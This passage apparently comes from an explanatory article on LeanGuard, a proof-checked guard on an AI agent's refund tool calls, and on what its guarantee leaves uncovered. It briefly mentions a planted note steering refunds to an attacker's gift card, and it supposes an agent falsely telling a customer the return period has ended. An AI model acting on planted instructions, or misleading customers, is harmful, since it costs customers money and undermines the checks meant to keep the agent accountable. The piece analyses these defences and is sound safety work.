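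This guarantee prevents a planted note from sending the money to an attacker's gift card, and it prevents an agent that repeats a call from using the same approval twice. But the customer can still lose out in at least three ways.

The approval itself may be wrong. If the customer writes, "Yes, but send it to my new card," and the software that converts the conversation into an approval records the old card, a refund to the old card matches the approval exactly and the checker allows it. Sankar and colleagues state that LeanGuard's proof does not cover this conversion. In their customer-service tests, a language model did the conversion, and one of the incorrect approvals omitted a limit the customer had set on the payment.

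The rule also doesn't require the shop to pay anyone. An agent could wrongly tell a customer that the return period has ended, make no tool call, and still satisfy the rule. So could a shop that never issued a refund. The shop could add a second rule requiring its software to request a refund or refer the case to a person within a day of scanning a parcel. It could also prove that its software follows this rule, assuming its computers keep running, because both events happen inside that software. But the proof would cover only the parcels that the warehouse had scanned.

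Finally, the approval and the record may both be correct even if the customer never receives the money. The bank may return the transfer weeks later, when the record already lists the refund as complete. The payment company's reply may also get lost. LeanGuard's reservation then prevents a second payment, but if the first one failed, the customer has to wait until somebody investigates. The shop can prove that its software keeps the case open until the bank confirms the transfer, but not that the bank will confirm it.

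The theorem remains true in all three cases. It guarantees that no tool call creates a record the written rules forbid. It does not guarantee that "approved" matches what the customer agreed to, which depends on the adapter, or that the rules protect the customer's interests, which depends on the specification. Moving the problem to the adapter and the specification still helps, because people can read a few hundred lines of rules and compare an adapter's reports with real orders, but nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters in the same way.
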